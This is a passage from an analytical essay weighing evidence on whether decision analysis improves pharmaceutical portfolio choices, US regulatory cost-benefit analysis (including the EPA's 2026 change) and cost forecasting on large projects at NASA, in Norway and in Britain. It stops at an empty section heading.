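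Comparing AstraZeneca with its rivals would help to separate the framework's effect from changes across the industry. *Decision Frameworks in Pharma*, a blog post by the consultancy IDEA Pharma, compares the different frameworks that Pfizer, Genentech and Eli Lilly use. If success rates at such companies rose over the same years, a shared cause, such as better genetics or a retreat from difficult diseases, could explain some of AstraZeneca's rise.

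AstraZeneca probably got better at choosing projects, since its success rate rose a lot and the framework addressed a problem the company had found in its own records. But the framework is only loosely related to portfolio decision analysis. Most of its five questions concern biology and safety, and a company can answer them without calculating an rNPV or ranking its projects by value for money. The rise is therefore better evidence for asking hard scientific questions early than for any method of dividing a budget.

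### How good are the predictions?

Hampson (2021), a statistician at Novartis, writes that drug companies often start from the industry's average success rate and adjust it by judgment for each project. She criticizes this approach for lacking transparency. Novartis has since piloted a more formal method that combines data from earlier trials with experts' judgments about what those trials did not measure.

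Judgment alone can be a poor guide to whether a trial will succeed. In one survey, 740 lead investigators estimated the chance that their own clinical trial would achieve its main aim. Their estimates were too optimistic and, on average, no more accurate than answering 50% every time. Only 17% of the investigators contacted replied, and people who run a trial have more reason to be hopeful than a company's portfolio analysts do. But project teams inside companies have similar reasons to be hopeful, which supports SmithKline Beecham's decision to have a separate team do the valuations.

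A company also needs forecasts that distinguish between projects, and statistical models may help. The consultancy ZS reports a test by its partner Intelligencia, whose machine-learning algorithm assessed cancer drugs at the start of phase II. The algorithm correctly identified 75% of the drugs that were later approved and 78% of those that were not.

Despite these figures, most of the drugs the algorithm picks could still fail. If 100 out of 1,000 such drugs would win approval, the algorithm would pick 75 of them along with 198 that would fail, so only 27% of its picks would succeed. It would classify 78% of the drugs correctly, whereas predicting failure for every drug would be correct for 90%. The algorithm would still be informative, because only about 3% of the drugs it rejected would succeed.

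The value of this information depends on how much it costs to develop a drug and how much an approved drug is worth. Suppose taking a drug from phase II to approval costs 60 million on average, allowing for the chance of stopping early. If an approved drug is worth 1,500 million, the company breaks even at a 4% chance of success and should drop the drugs that the algorithm rejects. If an approved drug is worth 3,000 million, the company breaks even at 2% and should fund them all, unless its budget is too small. The claim also comes from a company that sells the predictions and a partner that uses them. Publishing the predictions before the trials finish and comparing them with those of the companies' own analysts would be a more convincing test.

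Sales forecasts may be worse than forecasts of success. The Timmerman Report describes a Boston Consulting Group study that found essentially no correlation between the peak sales companies predicted for a drug at approval and its actual peak sales. Companies have presumably dropped many drugs with low forecasts before approval, which would weaken the correlation among the rest. But if sales forecasts do contain little information, a company that ranks its drugs by rNPV is partly ranking them by error. Under Smith and Winkler's correction, it should then give nearly all drugs of the same kind the same sales value and choose among them by cost and chance of success.

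When Mark Fishman headed Novartis's research institute, he kept sales forecasts out of early decisions. The company later brought them in because it thought its research had become too academic. Comparing the drugs chosen under each policy would be informative, but their sales won't be clear for many years.

### Why drug research is easier to measure

Unlike most boards, a large drug company makes many similar decisions at the same few points in each drug's development, and a trial usually gives a result within a few years. In 2010, GlaxoSmithKline had 147 projects in trials, under review or approved for launch, according to Ding and colleagues. Some companies also have long records of their forecasts. *Probability Assessments to Support Portfolio Management at Eli Lilly* (Persinger and Andersen, 2025) evaluates 26 years of Lilly's forecasts.

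A 26-year record of forecasts can provide a useful test of their accuracy. A company that makes 30 forecasts a year would have 780, enough for ten equal groups of 78, sorted by predicted chance of success. In a group with a predicted success rate of 30%, luck would usually move the actual rate by no more than about 10 percentage points either way, so the company would notice if only 15% succeeded.

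Testing whether a new method improves the choice of projects takes more data. By the same calculation as before, detecting a rise in the phase II success rate from 20% to 30% would take about 290 projects in each group. GlaxoSmithKline had 56 projects in phase II in 2010, so it would need many years. The whole industry had roughly 1,800 compounds in phase II at that time. If companies pooled their forecasts and results, they could compare methods much sooner, while adjusting for the disease, the type of drug and how novel the target was.

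Pooling would still leave out the drugs that companies dropped. A company could learn about some of these by using a lottery to choose among projects close to its funding cut-off. It would expect to lose little by doing so, because it expects such projects to give about the same value for money. If the projects that analysts had ranked slightly higher did no better over many lotteries, the company would know that its ranking made finer distinctions than the analysis could support. To test the larger differences in the ranking, a company would have to fund some projects that its analysts considered poor, which few companies would agree to do.

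## Has cost-benefit analysis improved government regulation?

Companies rarely publish the analyses behind their investments, but US government agencies publish theirs for most major regulations. Researchers can so check what an analysis contained, whether the agency said it used the analysis, and sometimes whether the predictions came true. Cost-benefit analysis has very probably improved some rules, but nobody has shown that it has improved regulation in general. Most studies of the question could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

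### What an agency has to produce

A regulatory impact analysis is a government's estimate of the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. In 1981, Ronald Reagan ordered agencies not to adopt a rule unless its benefits exceeded its costs. Bill Clinton's 1993 order required only that the benefits "justify" the costs, which lets agencies consider benefits that nobody can price.

*Improvements in SEC Economic Analysis since Business Roundtable* (Ellig 2016) describes four main parts of the analysis. The agency identifies the problem and its cause, sets out alternatives (including weaker, stricter and non-federal ones), estimates the benefits, and estimates the costs to society. It measures both benefits and costs against a baseline of what would happen without the rule. An agency must quantify the benefits of a rule and its alternatives if the rule's economic effects reach $100 million a year.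 It must formally analyse the uncertainty only if those effects reach $1 billion, so most of these analyses can leave out the probabilities that decision analysts would insist on.

The benefits of health and safety rules depend heavily on the value of a statistical life, which is a price for small reductions in the risk of death, not for a particular person's life. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* explains it with an example. If people will pay an average of $10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 of them would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million.

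The agency sends its analysis to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), where the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews it. In 2006 the OMB reviewed 600 rules, taking an average of 56 days each. It accepted 69% with changes and 27% as they were. Not all of those changes came from economic analysis, because the office also checks that rules fit the president's policies.

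### Leaded petrol

The Reagan administration took office in 1981 planning to scrap a rule that limited lead in petrol. It ended up adopting a much tighter limit than the one it had inherited. Christopher DeMuth, who was in charge of reviewing the rule at the OMB, said that "a very fine piece of analysis" had persuaded everyone that lead was far more harmful than they had thought. Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, give the main estimates:

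| Effect of the tighter limit | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults | more than $18 billion |
| Less medical treatment and remedial teaching for children | almost $2 billion |
| Less wear on exhausts, spark plugs and oil | about $3 billion |
| Less pollution from cars that leaded petrol had damaged | about $600 million |
| Cost to refiners | less than $2 billion |

The adult health benefit was by far the largest, and it relied on a long chain of reasoning from petrol to lead in the blood, to blood pressure, to illness and death. Without it, the rule's benefits still exceeded its costs by about $3.6 billion, just below the published range of $4 billion to $20 billion over four years, so an official who doubted the blood pressure research could still support the tighter limit.

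The analysts also used their model of the refining industry to improve the regulation's design. Refiners could already trade permits to use lead, and the analysts found that letting them save credits for early reductions would cut costs by another $200 million.

As with the British manufacturer's board, this is good evidence that analysis changed a choice, because the administration had already made clear what it would otherwise do. DeMuth ran the review, so he had some reason to credit it, and other pressures may have contributed. The billions are also forecasts, but the estimated benefits were so much larger than the costs that the forecasts could have been badly wrong without making the tighter limit a mistake.

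### How good are the analyses?

Most analyses are much less complete. Hahn and Dudley examined 74 analyses of environmental rules from three administrations, and Hahn and Tetlock report that 69% of them gave no figure for net benefits, which are benefits minus costs. The analyses hardly improved over time. Those completed by the end of 1990 included an average of 30.0 items from a 76-item checklist, and later ones included 30.5.

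Some of the gaps are excusable because certain benefits are very hard to price, but others are not. Of 60 analyses that estimated some of a rule's costs and considered at least one alternative, 11 gave no costs for the alternatives, even though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already had models that could have produced them. Two others estimated how many lives a rule would save but did not multiply that number by the value of a statistical life. If an agency estimates costs for only one option, it can use the analysis to decide whether to adopt that option, but not to find a better one.

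Early European analyses were weaker still. Renda checked all 70 analyses, called impact assessments, that the European Commission had completed for major proposals by June 2005. Of these, 19% gave a best estimate of total costs, compared with 65% in the American sample, and 13% gave one for total benefits, compared with 22%. The share that put figures on at least some costs or benefits fell every year from 2003 to 2005. The two studies used different scorers and standards, and the European system was new, so these results are weak evidence of how well it works today.

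*The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008* rated every major rule that US agencies proposed that year on 12 criteria, with 0 to 5 points each for quality, whereas a checklist records only whether an item is present. The average was 27 out of 60. Rules about how the government spends money averaged 17, and the rest averaged 32. The raters didn't check the underlying data or ask whether the rules themselves were good policy.

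### Do the analyses change the rules?

The people who carry out cost-benefit analyses think they have improved regulation. Morgenstern asked economists about 12 EPA rules they had worked on, and all of them said the analysis had improved the rule. They reported that it had lowered costs in all 12 cases and raised benefits in five. Some said it had helped settle details, such as how strict a limit should be, but had rarely led the agency to consider a completely different solution. These economists were judging their own work, but they could also see changes that outsiders would not know about.

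Farrow looked for a general effect of review in 69 rules that agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991. If review works, it should stop the rules that cost the most per life saved. Hahn and Tetlock report that the rejected rules were only slightly more expensive than the accepted ones, and that final rules were no better than proposed ones.

Farrow's result is weaker evidence against analysis than it looks, partly because costs per life saved vary so widely. They range from $100,000 for a 1993 rule on childproof lighters to more than $100 billion for a 1991 rule on solid waste. If two-thirds of rules fall within a factor of ten of the typical cost, a simple comparison of rejected rules with the rest could reliably detect only a difference of nearly fivefold or more, even if reviewers had rejected half of the 69 rules.

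Cost per life saved can also rise when a rule gets better. Suppose a rule saves 100 lives for $100 million, and a stricter version would save 150 lives for $250 million. The cost per life rises from $1 million to about $1.7 million. But if each statistical life is worth $10 million, the net benefit rises from $900 million to $1,250 million. Some improvements like the leaded petrol one would therefore count as failures on Farrow's measure.

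Shapiro and Morrall (2012), in *The triumph of regulatory politics*, studied 109 major rules from 2000 to 2009 and found little correlation between how much information a rule's analysis contained and the rule's net benefits. Both had worked in the White House review office and supported cost-benefit analysis, so this was not the result they wanted. Politics mattered more. In The Regulatory Review's *Appreciating the Politics Inside Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2012), they report that 17 of 25 rules that drew few public comments and were not issued in the last six months of an administration had above-median net benefits, while 30 of 44 more political rules were below the median.

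The agencies estimated the net benefits themselves, which could distort the results. Suppose a thin analysis puts a rule's net benefits at $500 million when they are really $300 million. A thorough analysis leads the agency to a better version, with net benefits correctly estimated at $400 million. The rule has improved by $100 million, but it would look $100 million worse in this kind of study. In a possible sign of such distortion, Shapiro and Morrall found that rules with reported net benefits between zero and $100 million had thinner analyses than the rest. They suspect that some agencies cut corners to get a positive number.

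Other evidence suggests that political considerations usually override the analysis when the two conflict. Shapiro (2006), in *Politics and Regulatory Policy Analysis*, notes that the White House returned only 16 rules to agencies in Clinton's eight years, although many rules had costs above their benefits. Under George H. W. Bush it returned between 21 and 29 a year for three years, then nine in the year he ran for re-election. Shapiro also describes how, in a Reagan administration dispute over air quality standards, officials who wanted lighter regulation prevented further analysis that might have supported a stricter standard.

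Williams (2008), in *The Influence of Regulatory Economists in Federal Health and Safety Agencies*, argues that outsiders can't measure influence in this way, because most decisions change in internal discussions that agencies never publish. Williams, who had spent more than 25 years as a government economist, interviewed senior economists at health, safety, environmental and security agencies. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated their actual influence at about 5 on average and thought it should be about 7.5. Economists may well overrate their own influence, but their answers ranged from 2 to 10, so an average across all agencies could hide a few where analysis matters a great deal.

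The 2008 scorecard partly supports this. About 20% of proposed rules showed signs that the analysis had influenced a significant decision, while more than 40% showed no sign that the agency had used it. Agencies also made more use of the better analyses. That could mean good analysis persuades officials, but an agency that intends to listen to its economists is also likely to give them more time and better data. The raters judged both quality and use from the same documents, so an agency could score highly on both just by explaining itself well.

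### How accurate are the forecasts?

A few researchers have compared the estimated costs and benefits of rules with what happened after the rules took effect. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson did this for 28 rules and concluded that agencies often overestimated the costs and probably the benefits too. The OMB later compared 47 rules and found that agencies were much more likely to overestimate benefits than to underestimate them, and slightly more likely to overestimate costs. The estimated ratio of benefits to costs therefore tended to be too high.

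Such errors can reverse a decision in either direction. For a 1987 rule on formaldehyde in workplaces, the forecast benefits were at least ten times the actual benefits, and the forecast costs were twice the actual costs. With errors of that size, a rule that appears to return $3 for every dollar of cost actually returns 60 cents. For a 1977 rule on a pesticide used on grapes, the forecast benefits were about right, but the forecast costs were 20 times the actual costs. A rule with that error could appear to return only 50 cents per dollar when it actually returns $10.

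Selection could explain part of the pattern, but not why costs came out lower than forecast. If agencies favour rules whose benefits look large compared with their costs, the optimizer's curse means that adopted rules will do worse than forecast on average. Their costs should also come out higher than forecast, because a rule is more likely to pass if the agency has underestimated its cost. The usual explanation for the lower costs is that companies find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. Another is that analysts assume everyone will obey the rule. If some companies don't, both the costs and the benefits will be lower than forecast.

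Neither comparison used a random sample of rules. Harrington later found that small changes to the OMB's list could drastically change its conclusion. Hahn and Tetlock think it is too early to say that the errors tend in any one direction.

### Why support analysis anyway?

Hahn and Tetlock conclude that there is no evidence of a significant general effect, yet they want governments to do more analysis. One of their reasons is that the effect is hard to measure, so a lack of evidence is not very alarming. Another is that officials may never propose the worst rules if they know economists will examine them. Studies of proposed rules would miss this benefit, as well as any good rules that officials abandoned because they expected trouble at review.

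Their third reason is that analysis is cheap compared with what is at stake, as it was at Kodak and Chevron. An average study of a major rule costs about $700,000, and the White House review adds about $20,000. At 100 major rules a year, the total is $72 million. Hahn and Tetlock believe that analysis has raised the net benefits of many individual rules by at least $1 billion a year. They admit they cannot prove this, but far smaller gains would still cover the cost.

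They also looked at 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 for which agencies had put dollar values on most of the effects, and found that 14 probably had costs above their benefits. Stopping those 14 would have saved more than $250 million a year. However, some may have had benefits that nobody valued in dollars. Agencies adopted all 14, which shows that an unfavourable analysis often doesn't stop a rule.

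The $720,000 excludes the cost of delay, which could be far larger. If a rule has net benefits of $500 million a year, a 56-day delay loses about $77 million, over 100 times the cost of the analysis. Some of that time would pass anyway while lawyers and other agencies read the rule, and Shapiro finds little evidence that rules take longer to produce than they did before the requirements. Still, if analysis delays a valuable rule by even a few weeks, it has to improve the rule by much more than $720,000 to be worthwhile.

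### What happened when courts demanded better analysis

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, provides a stronger test. When Ellig wrote in 2016, no president had applied the executive orders on analysis to independent agencies such as the SEC. But judges interpreted the SEC's statute as requiring cost-benefit analysis, and between 2005 and 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against three of its rules partly because the analysis was poor. The last and most important case concerned a rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors. The court said the SEC had not estimated what companies would pay, although it had evidence it could have used, and had used inconsistent figures for how often shareholders would use the rule.

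These rulings came close to a natural experiment, because outsiders imposed the change and few people had expected it. The SEC issued new guidance in 2012 and brought economists in when it started work on each rule. Its staff of financial economists with doctorates grew from 30 in 2011 to 73 in 2015.

Ellig compared seven SEC rules from before the guidance with seven from after it. The average score for quality of analysis rose from 4.4 to 8.3 out of 20, approaching the average of 10.7 for agencies under the president's direct control. The score for whether the SEC said it had used any of the analysis rose from 1.6 to 3.0 out of 5. But the score for choosing the option with the highest net benefits, or explaining why not, rose only from 0.1 to 0.3, which could easily be due to chance. The SEC still rarely had enough figures to calculate the net benefits of its options.

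Analysis can guide a decision by comparing how the options would work, even without calculating their net benefits, as the SEC's 2014 reform of money market funds shows. Investors could redeem shares in these funds for a fixed $1 even when the underlying assets were worth slightly less, so those who left first in a crisis gained at the expense of the rest. The SEC's economists found that large institutions were much more likely than ordinary savers to withdraw quickly, and that money flowed into funds holding government debt during a crisis. The SEC therefore ended the fixed price for institutional funds that held company debt, but not for savers' funds or government debt funds.

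This evidence calls for caution. One person, who had helped create the scoring system, rated all 14 SEC rules and could presumably tell which came later. The rules also covered different subjects, though Ellig reports in The Regulatory Review's *Systematic Study Shows Improvement in SEC Economic Analysis* that the improvement remained after he adjusted for other differences. After losing in court for ignoring economic effects, the SEC also had a new reason to say it had considered them, whether or not they influenced its rules.

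There is therefore fairly good evidence that the threat of losing in court improved the SEC's analysis, weaker evidence that it changed the SEC's decisions, and no evidence on whether investors are better off. Some critics think this kind of pressure can make analysis worse. Schwartz and Nelson, whom Ellig cites, argue that the SEC greatly overstated the cost of a 2012 rule on minerals from conflict zones because it felt obliged to produce a number.

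### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

The EPA no longer puts a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants. It announced the change on 12 January 2026 in its analysis of a rule on gas and oil turbines, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The agency still estimates what rules cost industry and how much pollution they prevent. Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) reports that the agency will resume pricing the benefits once its models meet "rigorous" standards.

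The omission is large because these two pollutants have accounted for most of the estimated benefits of all federal regulation for several decades. As recently as 2024, the EPA estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent.

The EPA argues that its old estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. Economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute, reply that the agency had published ranges and tests of its assumptions for decades, and that outside scientists had repeatedly approved its methods. They also point out that costs are uncertain, yet the turbine analysis has only six lines on that uncertainty and still includes the costs.

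When an agency is unsure how large a rule's benefits are, it should give a range rather than no figure. If a rule costs $100 million and its health benefits are between $150 million and $900 million, it is worth having across that whole range. But if the agency publishes only the cost, the rule looks like a loss of $100 million. Even if the EPA's highest estimate of the 2024 limit's benefits was ten times too high, each dollar spent would still bring more than $7 in benefits.

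Leaving out either costs or benefits can reverse the apparent result. Resources for the Future's researchers studied rules that the first Trump administration wanted to repeal. They found that repealing some of them, including a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas sites, looked worthwhile if they counted only the savings to industry but made society worse off once they included the lost benefits. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, says in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that the turbine rule, which weakened earlier limits, looks good only because the EPA ignores the harm to health.

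The change does not abolish the limits on air pollution. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the Clean Air Act mostly requires the EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health benefits. Presidents ordered the analysis, and it is separate from the legal test that a standard must pass. On this view, critics exaggerate what the EPA has done, but the analysis also never legally constrained these decisions much, even when it was done well.

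Presidents can change how strictly agencies follow such orders, and the EPA's practice has changed from one administration to the next. The first Trump administration left the benefits of reducing particles out of its case for revising a rule on mercury from power plants, and the Biden administration went back to the usual methods. Gould (2024) argues that both parties have reasons to keep the requirement for cost-benefit analysis, so they fight over how agencies carry it out. The requirement can therefore last for decades even if each government drops the parts of the analysis that would embarrass it.

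Congress and the courts can constrain agencies more firmly. Clinton's order gives nobody a new right to sue over a bad analysis, but a court can intervene if a statute requires an agency to consider costs or benefits, or if the agency relies on the analysis to defend its rule. The SEC lost its cases on these grounds, and so did the EPA in the Supreme Court in 2015. The EPA had refused to consider costs when deciding whether to regulate toxic emissions from power plants, although its own analysis put the cost of regulating at $9.6 billion a year.

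The EPA's decision may even suggest that the figures had some influence, since an administration that thought they made no difference would have had little reason to remove them. But they may have influenced public opinion rather than the rules. The law did not let the EPA base the standard on a comparison of costs and benefits, yet the agency put the 4,500 deaths and the $77 in the first paragraph of its 2024 press release.

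Outside researchers can still estimate costs and benefits. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that dirtier air from repealing standards for cars and power plants will cost about $780 billion, in addition to the lost climate benefits. Critics can use that estimate in public debate, but the EPA does not have to weigh it against industry's savings when choosing among its options.

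## Does probabilistic risk analysis reduce cost and schedule overruns on large projects?

Governments' cost forecasts for their own roads, railways and spacecraft are easier to check than their forecasts for the cost of rules, because a finished project has a final bill. Norway and Britain have recorded smaller overruns since they began correcting project estimates for uncertainty or past errors. But a bigger budget reduces the recorded overrun even if the project costs as much as before. There is little evidence that these methods make projects cheaper, and apparently none that they have stopped bad projects.

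### How a cost and schedule simulation works

The analyst divides the project into items and estimates a low, most likely and high cost for each. A Monte Carlo simulation, like the one for the oil well, combines these estimates into a distribution of the total cost. The organization then sets its budget at a chosen level of confidence. In this section, a P70 budget is one that the project has a 70% chance of not exceeding. The contingency is the money budgeted above the basic estimate to cover costs that may or may not arise.

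Suppose a project has ten items. Each will most likely cost 10 million but could cost anything from 9 to 14 million, with the probability falling in a straight line on either side of the peak. The most likely figures add up to 100 million. But the average cost of an item is (9 + 10 + 14)/3 = 11 million, so the average total is 110 million. A budget of 100 million is too low even though nobody has been optimistic about any single item.

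The spread of the total depends on whether the items' costs rise and fall together. Each of the ten items has a standard deviation of about 1.08 million. If the items are independent, a saving on one often offsets an overrun on another, and the total has a standard deviation of √10 × 1.08, or 3.4 million. If they all rise and fall together, the total's standard deviation is 10 × 1.08, or 10.8 million.

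| Result, in millions | Independent items | Items that move together |
|---|---|---|
| Range with an 80% chance of containing the total | 106 to 114 | 97 to 126 |
| P70 budget | 112 | 116 |
| P85 budget | 114 | 123 |

Assuming independence therefore makes the range about three times narrower than assuming full correlation. Real projects fall between the two, because a labour shortage or a late design raises the cost of many items at once. Even a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of items nearly doubles the standard deviation compared with independence. If an analyst assumes independence but the items move together, the budget calculated as P85 has only about a 65% chance of being enough.

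Delays also cost money, because staff stay on the payroll. A joint simulation therefore draws a duration for each task as well as a cost. It separates costs that grow with time, such as wages, from those that don't, such as materials. It also adds specific risks, such as a failed test, each with its own probability. NASA (2012) defines the joint confidence level as the probability that a project meets both its cost and schedule targets. A project with a 70% chance of meeting each target has a 49% chance of meeting both if cost and delay are unrelated, and a 70% chance if it always meets both or neither.

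Simulating a range for each item works best on straightforward projects. AACE International (2022), an association of cost engineers, recommends the method only when a project has a well-defined scope, no new technology and minimal complexity. Many of the projects with the worst overruns don't meet those conditions. When a design is still vague, some of the biggest costs may come from items that nobody has listed yet, and widening the ranges on the listed items accounts for them poorly.

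### How large are overruns, and what causes them?

Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues have compiled the best-known record of overruns. Its averages include 157% for Olympic Games, 96% for dams, 73% for information technology and 40% for rail, according to *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles. Other researchers have found much smaller overruns. *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) cites averages of 5.9% for 163 Canadian road projects and 7.9% for 620 mostly small Norwegian ones.

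The choice of baseline can produce much of such a difference. If a road is first roughly estimated at 60 million, is estimated at 100 million at final approval and ends up costing 110 million, the overrun is 83% against the first estimate and 10% against the second. The 83% figure is relevant to whether the government should have started planning the road, and the 10% figure to whether it should have built it.

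Researchers also disagree about the causes of overruns. Flyvbjerg emphasizes optimism and "strategic misrepresentation", in which promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval. Peter Love and colleagues reply that complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting explain overruns better, and that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* finds that design changes, increases in scope and rising prices are repeatedly listed as causes in reviews of large projects.

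These explanations can overlap. A promoter who knows a station will need a second entrance can leave it out of the estimate, and the entrance will later appear in the records as a change of scope. The optimizer's curse would also produce some overrun even without any bias. Cantarelli and colleagues consider the dispute far from settled.

The cause of overruns affects which remedy is likely to work. If a project's own staff choose the ranges for a simulation, their optimism carries over into the result, and a promoter who wants a low budget can narrow the ranges. Reference class forecasting, which relies on the overruns of similar past projects, can allow for bias, scope changes and bad luck without separating them, if they affect new projects about as much as they affected old ones.

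### NASA's 70% rule

NASA tried an early form of probabilistic estimating in the 1960s but dropped it in 1967 after concluding that the effect on accuracy did not justify the cost. Since 2009 it has required a joint simulation of cost and schedule for its major projects. It budgets each project for a 70% chance of meeting both its cost and schedule targets, but normally gives the project's managers only enough for a 50% chance and holds the rest in reserve above the project level.

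The early results looked very good. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015) covered 22 projects, ten of which had launched. Of those ten, five had stayed within budget and two had exceeded it by more than 10%. Of the 20 comparable projects in the decade before the policy, 17 went over budget, and average cost growth was 53%.

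But NASA had set new baselines for three of the ten projects after earlier plans failed. The Mars Science Laboratory finished 3% over its new budget but 83% over the $969 million that NASA had planned in 2006. These resets do not explain the whole improvement, since the other seven projects finished only about 3% over budget on average. However, smaller and simpler projects tend to launch sooner, and of the 12 projects still in development, one was already 37% over its baseline and another was about to get a new one.

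Averages can also depend on a single project. The US Government Accountability Office's page *NASA Acquisition Management* gives average cost growth of 3% in 2014, but this figure excludes the James Webb Space Telescope. At $8.8 billion, the telescope accounted for almost a fifth of the total cost of the 22 projects in the Inspector General's audit.

A later comparison found no benefit. Prince (2019), in *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy*, compared 13 missions that had a joint analysis with 25 that did not. Development costs grew between preliminary design and launch by an average of 28.0% with the analysis and 27.5% without it. Schedules grew by 29.1% and 27.7%, respectively. NASA does the analysis at about the end of preliminary design, so if it had helped managers control costs, the missions that had it should have shown less cost growth after that point.

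Prince's samples are too small to rule out a useful effect. Costs vary so much that the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 36 percentage points or more. He also counts Landsat 8 as a mission without a joint analysis, although the Inspector General lists one for it. Moving it to the other group would put the missions with a joint analysis about 4 points ahead, a difference that chance could easily produce.

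Prince's work also helps explain why the Inspector General's results looked so much better. He finds that the costs of 13 science missions grew by an average of 20.4% over the project's estimate at preliminary design, but by 4.5% over NASA's official commitment. The two sets of figures come from different records, but one likely reason for the gap is that the official commitment includes contingency, so NASA had already budgeted for much of the growth.

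The Inspector General examined nine of the analyses in depth and found significant weaknesses in five. Several project teams had also used the simulation to justify an existing estimate, setting the confidence level to match it. Even a good simulation cannot remove every cause of overruns. The Inspector General judged that NASA's process had a significant effect on only three of 14 common causes and some effect on another six. It does little about unstable funding, for example.

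### Norway's outside reviewers

Since 2000, outside consultants chosen by Norway's Ministry of Finance have reviewed large public projects and checked their estimates before parliament approves the money. The review originally applied to projects above 500 million kroner (about €60 million at the time). The threshold is now 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects, according to *The State Project Model for large investment projects*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

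The consultants make their own probabilistic estimate of the cost. Parliament usually approves a budget slightly below the P85, but the agency that runs the project has to work to a lower target, roughly the P50, and needs the ministry's consent to exceed it. The consultants also list features the agency could cut if costs rise too far.

*State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025) reports the costs of 94 projects. On average, they cost 4.4% more than the target but 4.8% less than the budget. About 41% cost less than the target and 74% stayed within the budget. Perfectly calibrated estimates would give 50% and a little under 85%, so the projects' estimates were slightly optimistic, but they were much better than the forecasts for Norway's oil fields. The two averages imply that the contingency was about 10% of the target and that projects spent a little under half of it.

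Welde and Klakegg conclude in *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) that better estimating combined with outside review can significantly reduce overruns. Only about a quarter of the 96 projects they studied had overruns. But there was no comparison with similar projects that had no review, so the results cannot show how much of the good performance came from the estimating and review.

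Odeck and colleagues compared Norwegian road projects from before and after the scheme began. Overruns fell, and the consultants' estimates were more accurate than those of the road authorities. But the authorities' own estimates did not become more accurate, because they went from underestimating costs to systematically overestimating them. An agency has good reason to overestimate if it gets more blame for an overrun than for an inflated budget. Outside reviewers also tend to be more cautious. *External quality assurance of defence investment projects*, from Norway's defence research institute (FFI), finds that they consistently rate uncertainty higher than the defence project teams do.

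Other changes may also have reduced overruns. The roads administration had begun using probabilistic estimates in the mid-1990s, before the scheme existed, and Norway's Auditor General had been pressing it to control costs. Odeck's earlier studies found that average overruns on Norwegian road projects fell from 7.9% in 1992–1995 to 4% in 2004–2007. He suggested that a reorganization of the administration might have contributed, especially on larger projects.

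### Britain's uplifts

In 2002 a review for the British Treasury found that 50 large public projects had cost on average 38% more than estimated. From 2003 the Treasury required departments to raise their estimates by an "optimism bias uplift" based on past overruns. The planners of an Edinburgh tram line were the first to use reference class forecasting in practice, according to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

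Analysts find the uplift by collecting similar finished projects and ranking them by overrun. If half of them overran by more than 15%, and a fifth by more than 30%, a new road estimated at 200 million would get a P50 budget of 230 million or a P80 budget of 260 million. The uplift depends heavily on the comparison group. A broad group such as "roads" contains many projects, but their overruns vary widely, while a narrow group may contain too few to give a reliable uplift. The stage of planning also matters, because early estimates usually leave more out. The Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* explains that the researchers therefore compare final results with estimates made at different approval points.

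Most tests of reference class forecasting apply it in hindsight to finished projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, looked at what happened after Britain adopted it. The 39 large British transport projects she studied, all approved after 2003 and completed before 2019, had an average overrun of 5%, compared with 38% in the Treasury's review.

The uplift alone could have produced this fall in overruns. If a project is estimated at 100 million and ends up costing 138 million, raising the estimate by 31% cuts the overrun from 38% to 5% without changing the project's cost. Park's figures include contingency in the estimates, so they can show that budgets became more realistic but not that construction became cheaper.

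Her two groups of projects also differ in scope, since the earlier one covered public procurement in general and the later one covered only transport. She left out cancelled and unfinished projects, which she notes would have included many of the worst. Requiring projects to start after 2003 and finish before 2019 also favours those that went quickly.

Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones that used Monte Carlo simulation. The American budgets were supposed to have a 70% chance of being enough, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them. This shortfall is very unlikely to be bad luck and suggests that the simulated ranges were too narrow or too optimistic. The British budgets were meant to have a 50% chance of being enough, and 62% of the projects stayed within them.

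After adjusting the British budgets to the same 70% level, Park found an average underrun of 4.7% in Britain and an average overrun of 7.7% in the United States. She reports a p-value of 0.03 for the difference, but her published averages and standard deviations give that figure only in a one-sided test for lower overruns in Britain. A two-sided test gives about 0.06. The two countries also differ in many ways other than their forecasting methods, so this is only moderate evidence that reference class forecasting works better than simulation.

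The British results varied more than the American ones, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points against 27, and ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. An uplift can correct the average for a group of projects without showing which of them will go badly wrong. Cantarelli and colleagues describe attempts to combine the two methods, for instance by starting from the past record and adjusting for details of the new project. In one simulated test, combining them gave smaller errors than either method alone.

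The National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) reported that over-optimism was still endemic in the British government ten years after the requirement was introduced. Planners can also offset the uplift by lowering their estimates. If they want a total of 100 million and know that the Treasury will add 30%, they can submit 77 million.

### Better budgets or cheaper projects?

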